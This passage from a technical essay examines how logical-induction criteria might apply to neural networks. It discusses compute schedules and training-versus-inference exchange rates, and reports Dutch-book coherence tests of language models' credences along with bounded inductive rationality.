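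Scaling experiments come closer, because researchers fix a recipe and vary its size. For example, Roberts and colleagues used 106 checkpoints with 5 to 901 million parameters, trained on roughly 50 million to 120 billion tokens. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes scaling laws as regularities over "a controlled experimental family" and warns against reading them as universal laws. If a developer changes the recipe, the new networks belong to a different family, and the old curve may not apply to them.

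### The same networks on a slower calendar

Even with the recipe fixed, the verdict can depend on when each network is in service. If the networks from the schedule above run in the same order, but network $k$ is in service from day $2^k$ through day $2^{k+1}-1$, then network 10 serves from day 1,024 through day 2,047.

The slower calendar fails the criterion. Training network $k$ takes about $1.2 \times 10^{14} \times 4^k$ operations, and on day $n$ of this calendar $4^k$ is at most $n^2$. The criterion ignores constant factors, so if the training text is also quick to generate, a trader can retrain the current network from scratch and run it every day and still count as efficient. It can then win its bets on the dated sentences $\chi_n$, as the earlier trader did by running its own copy of the network.

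On the original calendar, retraining the network takes $1.2 \times 10^{14} \times 4^n$ operations, which exceeds any polynomial limit as $n$ grows. The same networks in the same order might stay within a polynomial limit on another calendar.

Schedules can also use the resources in different proportions. The simple method for computing the 87,653rd digit of pi takes about 26 billion tokens. A network that can carry it out without mistakes has enough tokens on day 35 if it gets $2^n$ tokens on day $n$, and on day 18 if it gets $4^n$ and a large enough window. From day 18 through day 34, the first network still assigns 10% probability to each possible digit, while the second assigns nearly all its probability to one. A third schedule might include a table of pi's digits in the training text on day 5. All three schedules let size, data and reasoning grow without limit, but they define different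 belief sequences.

### Early attempts at an exchange rate

These differences would matter less if one resource replaced another at a fixed rate, because we could convert everything into a common unit. The rate is extreme for the digit of pi, where about 3.3 bits of memorised text replace 26 billion reasoning tokens. Researchers have measured average rates over whole sets of problems.

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 networks to play Hex, a game in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board. The networks learned with AlphaZero, a method that learns by playing against itself, and Jones varied the number of positions each one searched before a move. On a 9×9 board, ten times as much training compute reduced the search needed for the same level of play by a factor of about fifteen.

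A network that needs to search 225 positions could therefore manage with 15 after ten times as much training and with one after a hundred times as much. Training beyond that can't reduce the search further. The rate also relates multiples of training to multiples of search, so even here an operation of training doesn't replace a fixed number of search operations. The first tenfold increase saves 210 positions, while the second requires ten times as much additional training and saves 14.

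Jones had expected search to need much less compute than training, and suggests that it does because search has to find a good move in only one position, whereas training has to prepare the network for all of them. Small-board Hex also favours training, because perfect play is achievable and Jones's best networks matched a program that plays perfectly. In arithmetic, the equivalent would be to decide every statement correctly, which no finite network can learn to do.

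Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, asked a similar question about competition mathematics. They compared a language model that could search or revise its answers with one about 14 times larger that answered directly. For a fair comparison, the smaller model could spend everything saved on its training. If the larger model has $M$ times the parameters, this multiplies the smaller model's inference compute by

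$$M + 3\,\frac{D_{\text{pretrain}}}{D_{\text{inference}}}\,(M-1),$$

where the two $D$s are the tokens read in pretraining and the tokens written over the model's whole working life. The table applies the formula to the three workloads they studied, with $M = 14$.

| Tokens written per token of pretraining | Smaller model's inference compute multiplied by |
|---|---|
| 0.16 | 258 |
| 0.79 | 63 |
| 22 | 16 |

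Snell and colleagues sorted the questions into five levels of difficulty by how often the smaller model solved them. With a light workload, extra inference usually beat the larger model on easy and medium questions. On the hardest questions it helped very little, and the larger model was usually the better use of compute. A heavy workload also favoured the larger model. They concluded that the two kinds of compute cannot be exchanged one for one.

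Their exchange rate depends on how many other questions people will ask. That makes sense for a company with a budget, but it is odd in a measure of how long a network has thought about the twin prime conjecture.

### More recent measurements

Roberts and colleagues varied model size, training data and the number of attempts together. They modelled the loss as

$$L(N, D, k) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + \frac{G}{k^{\gamma}},$$

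where $k$ is the number of attempts and they fit the other letters to data. Each resource has its own term, which shrinks as that resource grows. No amount of extra attempts can push the loss below the part due to a small model or too little data, so exchange always runs out somewhere.

They also compared real checkpoints with the same training budget, $2.56 \times 10^{19}$ operations, and the same inference budget. On a set of simple reasoning questions, a model with 37 million parameters reached 57.9%, while the best model chosen by the usual rule, with 901 million parameters, reached 18.4%. By the compute formulas, the smaller model had read about 115 billion tokens and could make 27 attempts, while the larger model had read about 5 billion and could make one.

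Two equal totals thus gave very different results. But these are pass@k scores, which measure coverage and don't show that the small model's probabilities were better. All the models also had fewer than a billion parameters.

Training compute also combines different quantities. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) divided fixed compute budgets between pretraining and reinforcement learning for models of 20 to 680 million parameters. More reinforcement learning kept raising pass@1, and the best share for pretraining fell as the budget grew. But for the larger models, pass@16 stayed nearly flat or declined slightly during reinforcement learning, and using the same compute for more pretraining could be better.

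Toby Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* estimates from OpenAI's published results that, for commercial reasoning models, matching the gain from 100 times more inference typically takes 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. At that rate, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning is worth about 3.2 times more inference, compared with 15 times more search in Hex. *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, accepts much of Ord's analysis but objects that the data on reinforcement learning are thin and that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls fast. The second objection is a problem for any fixed rate, since an estimate made with last year's methods may not hold this year.

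Two ways of using inference compute can rank differently when measured in tokens than when measured in elapsed time. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling*, tested a 32-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics. One long chain of reasoning needed fewer tokens than a vote among several shorter ones, but the vote could reach the same accuracy 1.6 times faster because the attempts ran in parallel.

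Substituting extra inference for extra training seems to work best on problems that the network can already solve some of the time, since more attempts are useless if it never produces a correct solution. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) finds a weaker effect in a simple mathematical model, where the advantage of extra inference over extra training shrinks as the task gets harder. This is a serious limitation for logical induction, because harder sentences keep appearing in the list.

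### Training on a single problem

Some systems remove the boundary between training and inference. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, which writes proofs in Lean. A network with 3 billion parameters suggests steps, and a search program explores them. AlphaProof's main phase of reinforcement learning took about 80,000 TPU days (a TPU day is one day's work by one of Google's AI chips).

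If search fails on a hard problem, AlphaProof can generate many variants of it, such as simpler or more general statements, try to prove them and update the network's parameters on the results. It uses the same core learning algorithm as in the main phase. This produced proofs of three problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), taking two to three days for each. The table shows success rates on past IMO problems and on held-out problems from the Putnam competition for university students.

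| Compute per problem | Method | IMO | Putnam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU minutes | search | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 TPU hours | search | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 TPU days | training on variants | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 TPU days | training on variants | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Hubert and colleagues count all of this as inference because it happens after the problem arrives. But training steps, data and thinking time all increase together, because the network updates its parameters on proofs it has just found. At 500 TPU days per problem, 160 problems use as much compute as the whole main phase.

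With ordinary search, the final network tested by Hubert and colleagues solved about 30% of the IMO problems using only 300 simulations per problem. Earlier checkpoints could not reach that level even with far more search. Over the range tested, more search could not make up for the missing training.

A system of this kind can still have a computable belief state. For each sentence $\phi$, we start from the parameters of day $n$, train on variants of $\phi$ for a fixed number of steps, read off the probability and then restore the original parameters. But each probability then comes from a different network, so the probabilities of related sentences are even less likely to be consistent with each other.

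If the system instead keeps what it learned, its beliefs depend on the order of the questions. A network that has just trained on variants of one problem may do better or worse on the next. Two users who ask the same questions in different orders could therefore get different probabilities on the same day. The recipe must also fix the order before it defines a belief sequence.

### Total compute or several quantities

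There is a good case for measuring deductive time by total compute. The logical induction algorithm doesn't separate training from inference in the first place; it just does a certain amount of work to fill in each column. For a growing family, the corresponding total is

$$C_n = 6 N_n D_n + 2 N_n R_n S_n,$$

where $S_n$ is the number of sentences that get a price on day $n$. This removes the odd dependence on future users, because the length of the list determines how many questions there are. In the example schedule, training costs as much as answering 60 million questions. If the list contains $2^n$ sentences, training takes most of the compute up to day 25, and answering takes most of it from day 26 on.

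*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) offers a theoretical argument that supports the same conclusion. It treats training and search as two ways of using compute to approximate the same posterior, the distribution over answers that an ideal Bayesian would reach. Search uses compute on each query, while training uses it in advance and stores the result in the parameters. On this view, a well-designed recipe picks the mixture that needs the least compute, and the beliefs it produces improve steadily with $C_n$.

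*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) offers something close to a common unit for this. It uses Elo ratings, in which a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. If two agents draw independent attempts from the same source and the agent with the best result wins, an agent with ten times as many attempts as the other has exactly those odds. Independent sampling therefore gains 400 points for every tenfold increase in compute, and one can compare any other use of compute with that rate. Training in Jones's Hex experiments gained about 500 points for the same increase. But the ratings only compare competing results by quality, so they can't be used to tell whether a network that assigned a probability of 70% should have assigned 50%.

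Total compute is a problematic measure because the most compute-efficient mixture depends on the task. In the comparison by Roberts and colleagues, the best model had 37 million parameters on most tasks, but 149 million on a set of school science questions. In the pretraining study, the best division changed with the number of attempts that counted. A belief state has to assign probabilities to every kind of sentence at once, and a mixture that suits one kind will waste compute on another.

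Total compute determines whether an efficient trader can reproduce the prices by running the recipe. Each day has a new network, so the trader must train the network as well as run it to get the answer, and it can't do this if either step takes an enormous amount of compute. But total compute is a weak indicator of how good the beliefs are.

Measuring a network's deductive time this way requires its size, the amount of training data, the number of reasoning tokens and how many of those tokens depend on earlier ones. Days measured by several quantities can't always be ordered. A network with more of everything is at a later stage of the recipe than one with less. But if one network was trained on ten times as much data and another reasons ten times as long, neither is later until one chooses a schedule.

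## Finite tests in place of the limit

We can judge a single finite network by how much money a bettor could be certain of winning from it now, rather than over infinitely many days. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) gives one reason to want such a test, which is that the theory of logical inductors provides no effective estimate of how much computation a reasoner will need for a given task.

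Before the test, the evaluator chooses a finite set of sentences with known logical relations, a class of traders, and a tolerance $\varepsilon$. The network's credences serve as prices, as before. The network passes if no trader in the class can guarantee a profit above $\varepsilon$.

### The largest guaranteed profit

A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that makes money however things turn out. Bruno de Finetti proved in the last century that a finite list of probabilities is coherent exactly when nobody can make a Dutch book against it. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes the size of the best Dutch book as a score for language models:

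$$L(q) = \max_{\sum_i |b_i| \le 1}\ \min_{w}\ \sum_i b_i\,\big(w(\phi_i) - q(\phi_i)\big).$$

Here $q(\phi_i)$ is the network's price for sentence $\phi_i$, $b_i$ is the number of shares the trader buys (negative for a sale), and $w(\phi_i)$ is 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if it is false. The minimum covers every assignment of truth values that the logical relations allow, so it gives the trader's worst case. The trader is limited to one share in total, because otherwise doubling every bet would double the profit.

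Suppose a network gives a claim a credence of 0.7 and its negation 0.4. The best trader sells half a share of each:

| | Claim true | Claim false |
|---|---|---|
| Received for half a share of the claim | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Received for half a share of the negation | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Paid to the holder of the true sentence | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Profit | 0.05 | 0.05 |

For any such pair, the guaranteed profit is $|q(\phi) + q(\neg\phi) - 1|/2$, which also measures how far the credences are from coherent ones. Lowering each by 0.05 gives 0.65 and 0.35, which add up to 1, and no smaller adjustment to both would make them coherent. The network fails this test with a tolerance of 0.01 and passes with a tolerance of 0.1. The test doesn't require knowing whether the claim is true or waiting for a proof.

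The formula gives the same score of 0.05 to credences of 0.89 and 0.01, although at least one of them is badly wrong in terms of odds. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) uses a different betting rule that is more sensitive near 0 and 1. Its formula gives a score of about 0.010 to credences of 0.5 and 0.6, and about 0.057 to 0.89 and 0.01.

### A ladder of traders

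Dragonevskiy limits how many sentences a trader can combine in one bet. At level 2, a trader can bet on a sentence and its negation, or on the same sentence in two formats. Level 3 adds bets on three sentences linked by a rule of inference, and higher levels allow longer chains.

A network can pass at one level and fail at the next. Suppose it gives these credences, and gives each negation exactly the remainder:

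- "A is higher than B": 0.9
- "B is higher than C": 0.9
- "A is higher than C": 0.5

No two of these sentences conflict, so a level-2 trader finds no guaranteed profit. But the first two together imply the third, so its credence should be at least 0.8. A level-3 trader sells one-third of a share in each of the first two and buys one-third of a share in the last, which guarantees a profit of 0.10.

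Dragonevskiy's ladder theorem states that the guaranteed profit at each level equals the largest violation among the groups of sentences allowed at that level. For a fixed level, a computer can check all the groups in polynomial time. Checking the whole set for perfect coherence is NP-complete, so every known method takes exponential time on some inputs. A set of 300 logically independent sentences and their combinations has about $2 \times 10^{90}$ possible assignments of truth values. Any practical test therefore has to stop at some level.

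### Authors who contradict each other

The earlier example of two authors, one asserting $\phi$ and the other denying it, is an instance of another theorem by Dragonevskiy. Suppose each author's style appears in that author's own text with probability $(1+\rho)/2$ and in the other author's text with probability $(1-\rho)/2$. By Bayes' rule, a perfect next-token predictor assigns $\phi$ a credence of $(1+\rho)/2$ after a question in the first author's style and $(1-\rho)/2$ after a question in the second's. Setting $\rho = 0.2$ gives the earlier credences of 0.6 and 0.4.

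The theorem gives the trader's profit as $\rho$, based on a whole share on each side. Under the preprint's own limit of one share in total, the profit is $\rho/2$, or 0.10 here.

Training leaves this gap because the loss compares each prediction with the next token of the same passage and never compares two answers about $\phi$ with each other.

One objection is that the predictor is not making an error, since style is evidence about the author. Dragonevskiy accepts this but replies that the requirement of equal prices applies only to formats that the people deploying the network have declared equivalent. On this view, the training objective rewards imitation of the corpus, while users need an answer that doesn't depend on how they ask.

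I think this reply works when the choice of format is arbitrary, but someone has to decide which formats are arbitrary. "Is a tomato a fruit?" may deserve different answers in a botany lesson and a cooking class. Andrews recommends fixing a role for the model, such as a weather forecaster, and testing coherence within that role, because it is not clear that probabilities should agree across roles.

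The theorem also applies only when authors disagree. If every author asserts the same arithmetic theorem, a perfect predictor gives it probability 1 in every style, and there is no profit. The result therefore matters more for open conjectures and common mistakes than for settled mathematics.

### Exploitable answers in small models

Dragonevskiy tested three Qwen2.5 models and SmolLM3 on 600 groups of related statements. Some statements were about invented objects and others about real capitals, mountains, rivers and ages. The table leaves out a third format, numbered choices in Russian, because answers in that format barely correlated with answers in the others.

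| | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 3B | Qwen 7B | SmolLM3 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median profit, all main patterns | 0.024 | 0.000 | 0.0001 | 0.019 |
| Median on negations, Russian yes/no | 0.472 | 0.177 | 0.038 | 0.052 |
| Median on negations, English true/false | 0.165 | 0.001 | 0.105 | 0.117 |
| Mean profit between the two formats | 0.151 | 0.021 | 0.064 | 0.070 |

The first row is the measure chosen in advance, and Dragonevskiy had decided to abandon the project if it stayed below 0.05 for every model, which it did. The other rows are weaker evidence because they come from a later look at the same data, although the largest values are hard to dismiss. A two-sentence bet can never guarantee more than 0.50, so a median of 0.472 on negations means the smallest model typically gave a statement and its negation probabilities that were both near 1 or both near 0.

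The profit of 0.15 per unit stake is also the smallest model's average. The 7B model averaged 0.064, but its median profit was 0.43 on comparisons of mountain heights, 0.48 on river lengths, and close to zero on capitals and ages. It seems to have been inconsistent mainly about facts it had learned poorly.

The way the credences were read calls for some caution. In one discarded run, the letter for an answer option was also the first token of the Russian word for "true", which inverted the answers. The models had also been instruction-tuned, whereas the theorem about authors describes a pure text predictor, so the experiment does not test the theorem directly, though its results are consistent with it.

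Dragonevskiy then trained the 1.5B model with a penalty equal to the profit of the best level-2 trader. The median profit on new negations fell from 0.237 to 0.003, but two of the four runs collapsed, and their accuracy on simple chains of inference dropped to chance. The preprint describes two kinds of collapse, both of which are easy ways to avoid losing money to a logical trader. In one, the network gives everything a credence of 0.5, and in the other, it gives extreme credences that agree with each other but have little to do with the truth.

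Adding a term that rewarded accurate credences on known facts mostly solved this problem. Eight of ten runs were stable, the profit on negations stayed near zero, and accuracy on new facts was 84.8%, against 83.2% for models trained without the trader or the new term. The accuracy term alone did not reduce the profit between formats, so the trader was responsible for that reduction. One of four 7B runs with the same settings collapsed, but four later runs with adjusted settings did not.

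Dragonevskiy also predicted from the ladder that training at level 2 would not improve coherence at level 3. This held for statements joined by "and" in the first training experiment. But in all ten runs of the second experiment, coherence on chains of comparisons improved without direct training.

A later check makes the low scores of the larger Qwen models less impressive. Dragonevskiy measured confidence on a scale where 0 means a credence of 0.5 and 1 means complete certainty. The 7B model's confidence was about 1.0 almost everywhere, and even the least confident tenth of its answers reached 0.70 to 0.94, depending on the pattern. A confidence of 0.70 corresponds to a credence of about 0.95 or 0.05. A model that is nearly certain of everything can have coherent credences without having good reasons for them.

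This preprint has a single author and has had no external peer review. Language models acted as referees for an earlier draft, and Dragonevskiy kept the advance criteria in a project folder instead of a public registry. There seems to be no published criticism or independent replication so far.

### Independent measurements

*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) gives independent evidence that models are open to Dutch books. Andrews and Sarkar showed 15 models the last 60 daily returns of a stock and asked how likely the next return was to fall in various ranges. One model gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two neighbouring ranges but 0.8167 to the two combined. The parts add up to 0.7833, so a trader who buys a third of a share of each part and sells a third of a share of the whole gains about 0.011.

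The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Forecast accuracy varied much less, though more coherent models tended to be more accurate.

Andrews and Sarkar then varied how they questioned GPT-OSS-120B. Adding irrelevant notes could raise its incoherence about tenfold, and even a remark that the user's phone battery was at 70% raised it significantly. Averaging five answers helped only a little, because 95% of the answers were the same every time. But when the model priced all 14 events in one reply, the guaranteed profit fell almost to zero. A logical inductor also sets its prices together, so asking separate questions may understate how coherent a network can be when it considers related sentences together.

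*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested newer models on a different requirement. Suppose a newspaper is careful with probability 0.258, and the chance that a factory will close is 0.114 if the newspaper is careful and 0.374 if it isn't. The overall chance that the factory will close must then be 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374, or about 0.307. Potash asked seven models for each of these probabilities in separate conversations and compared the overall chance they gave with the one implied by their other three answers. The two differed by less than two percentage points on average for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Several other models were still inconsistent when Potash reworded the questions.

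*From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) reports that, in three model families, larger models were often less consistent on transitivity and simple implications.

### What the trader is allowed to know

None of these tests involves deductive time. Each examines a single belief state, so it can't show whether a network learns from proofs or improves with thought. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster who always answers 50% passes their checks on negation and paraphrase.

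Applying the tests to mathematics raises a further problem because, by the formula for $L(q)$, the profit depends on which truth assignments the trader has to consider. Suppose a network gives 10% to each possible value of the 87,653rd digit of pi. A trader who knows only that exactly one value is right has to consider all ten assignments, so the guaranteed profit is zero. Once the trader has computed the digit, only one assignment remains and the guaranteed profit is 90 cents.

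The network's credences are the same in both cases. The set of facts available to the trader corresponds to $D_n$, the theorems proven by day $n$. If the tester allows the trader everything that follows from the axioms, the test is for logical omniscience. If the tester allows only simple relations such as negation, a network that has deduced nothing may pass. So even a test on a single day requires the tester to choose a stage of the deductive process.

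### Repeating the test at several budgets

We can reintroduce deductive time by repeating the test with more reasoning on each run. The protocol below combines the methods of these studies with the definitions of logical induction. No published study seems to have carried out the full protocol.

1. Freeze the network and fix the wordings, the rule for reading credences, the level of the traders and the tolerance.
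2. Choose sentences that a known program can settle at very different costs, such as claims about early and late digits of pi. Include negations and other related sentences.
3. Set a series of budgets that double, for example from 1,000 to 32,000 reasoning tokens. Stop the network at each budget and read its credence. If it finishes early, carry its last credence forward.
4. At each budget, let a reference program run for a number of steps tied to that budget, and give the traders the results. This supplies a finite piece of a deductive process.
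5. Compute the guaranteed profit twice, once with only the simple logical relations and once with the program's results as well.
6. Look for traders who profit by buying at one budget and selling at another. Choose their rules on half of the sentences and test them on the other half.

The table shows why both calculations in the fifth step are useful. It uses an invented network and two claims about a certain digit, that it is even and that it is odd. The digit is even, and for simplicity the program already determines this at the lowest budget.

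| Reasoning tokens | Credence in "even" | Credence in "odd" | Profit if the trader doesn't know the digit | Profit if the trader knows it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| 2,000 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.01 | 0.47 |
| 4,000 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.02 |

Between 1,000 and 2,000 tokens, the credences become more coherent but less accurate. Only the last column shows that the network has not yet made progress on the digit.

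A trader who bought "even" at 0.70 and sold it at 0.98 would gain 28 cents, but this doesn't count against the network, because credences should move when a calculation finishes. The sixth step tests for movements that a trader can predict across many sentences, so it needs sentences that weren't used to choose the rule. Its result is an average with a margin of error, and the profit is not guaranteed.

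The evidence so far doesn't settle what such a test would find. In Potash's comparison, the two most coherent models used about 400 to 500 reasoning tokens per answer, while three less coherent ones used 4,400 to 7,200. When different wordings of the same question led a model to reason for longer, its answers were neither more nor less coherent. But Potash kept each model at one effort setting, so the experiment didn't directly vary how long a model reasoned. Andrews, however, cites work by Tak and colleagues in which models that used extra reasoning tokens complied much better with the standard axioms of rational preference.

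The kind of extra computation also matters. Paleka and colleagues had a forecaster generate related questions, answer them, and reconcile the answers. This improved consistency on the relations used in the reconciliation, but it did not reliably improve accuracy or consistency on other relations. The protocol should therefore include relations that the network was not specifically helped to satisfy.

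If profits fell steadily from 1,000 to 32,000 tokens, that would be good evidence that reasoning tokens act like days for those sentences over that range, but we still wouldn't know what happens at a million tokens.

### Decisions in place of theorems

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) keeps the endless sequence but drops the deductive process. At each decision in the sequence, the agent picks an option, estimates that option's reward, and receives a reward between 0 and 1. The day number counts decisions, and the agent learns from rewards instead of from proofs.

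The theory compares the agent with a class of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. A rational agent has to meet two conditions:

- Its estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average in the long run.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it by following its advice. It may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in those tests fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

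In one of their examples, round $t$ offers a choice between a certain reward $x_t$ and a bet that pays the $2^t$-th binary digit of pi, which is 0 or 1. One hypothesis always recommends the certain reward and promises exactly $x_t$. Following it always earns the promised amount, so the agent's estimate can fall below $x_t$ only finitely often. Another hypothesis recommends the bet and promises 0.49. If the agent can't predict the digits, following this advice earns about 0.50 on average, so the agent can't keep rejecting it either. The agent's estimates must therefore approach at least the larger of $x_t$ and 0.50, and its rewards must match those estimates on average. This requires nearly always taking the bet when $x_t$ is below 0.50 and the certain reward when it is above.

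Oesterheld and colleagues prove that such agents exist and need only slightly more computing time than the hypotheses they consider. In their construction, the hypotheses compete in an auction each round. The winning hypothesis determines the decision, pays the amount it promised and receives the reward. Every hypothesis also receives a regular allowance, so one with a bad record can eventually bid enough to be tried again.

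This suits neural networks in one respect, since many of them already make long series of decisions with a measurable reward, such as whether a proof passes a checker. But a frozen network that starts each decision afresh, with a fixed limit on computation, still fails if the class includes every hypothesis with a similar limit. One such hypothesis runs a copy of the network, recommends an option that the network doesn't choose, and promises a reward of 1. The network never follows this advice, so it never tests the hypothesis. (This assumes that the network keeps facing real choices and keeps estimating less than 1.)

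The theory also does not guarantee coherent probabilities, and Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a modified version could. They add that no theory can determine in practice what odds to accept on an unsolved problem such as Goldbach's conjecture. Both of the theory's conditions concern the long run, so an agent could value every bet on a distant binary digit of pi at 90 cents for the first billion rounds and still be rational by this standard.
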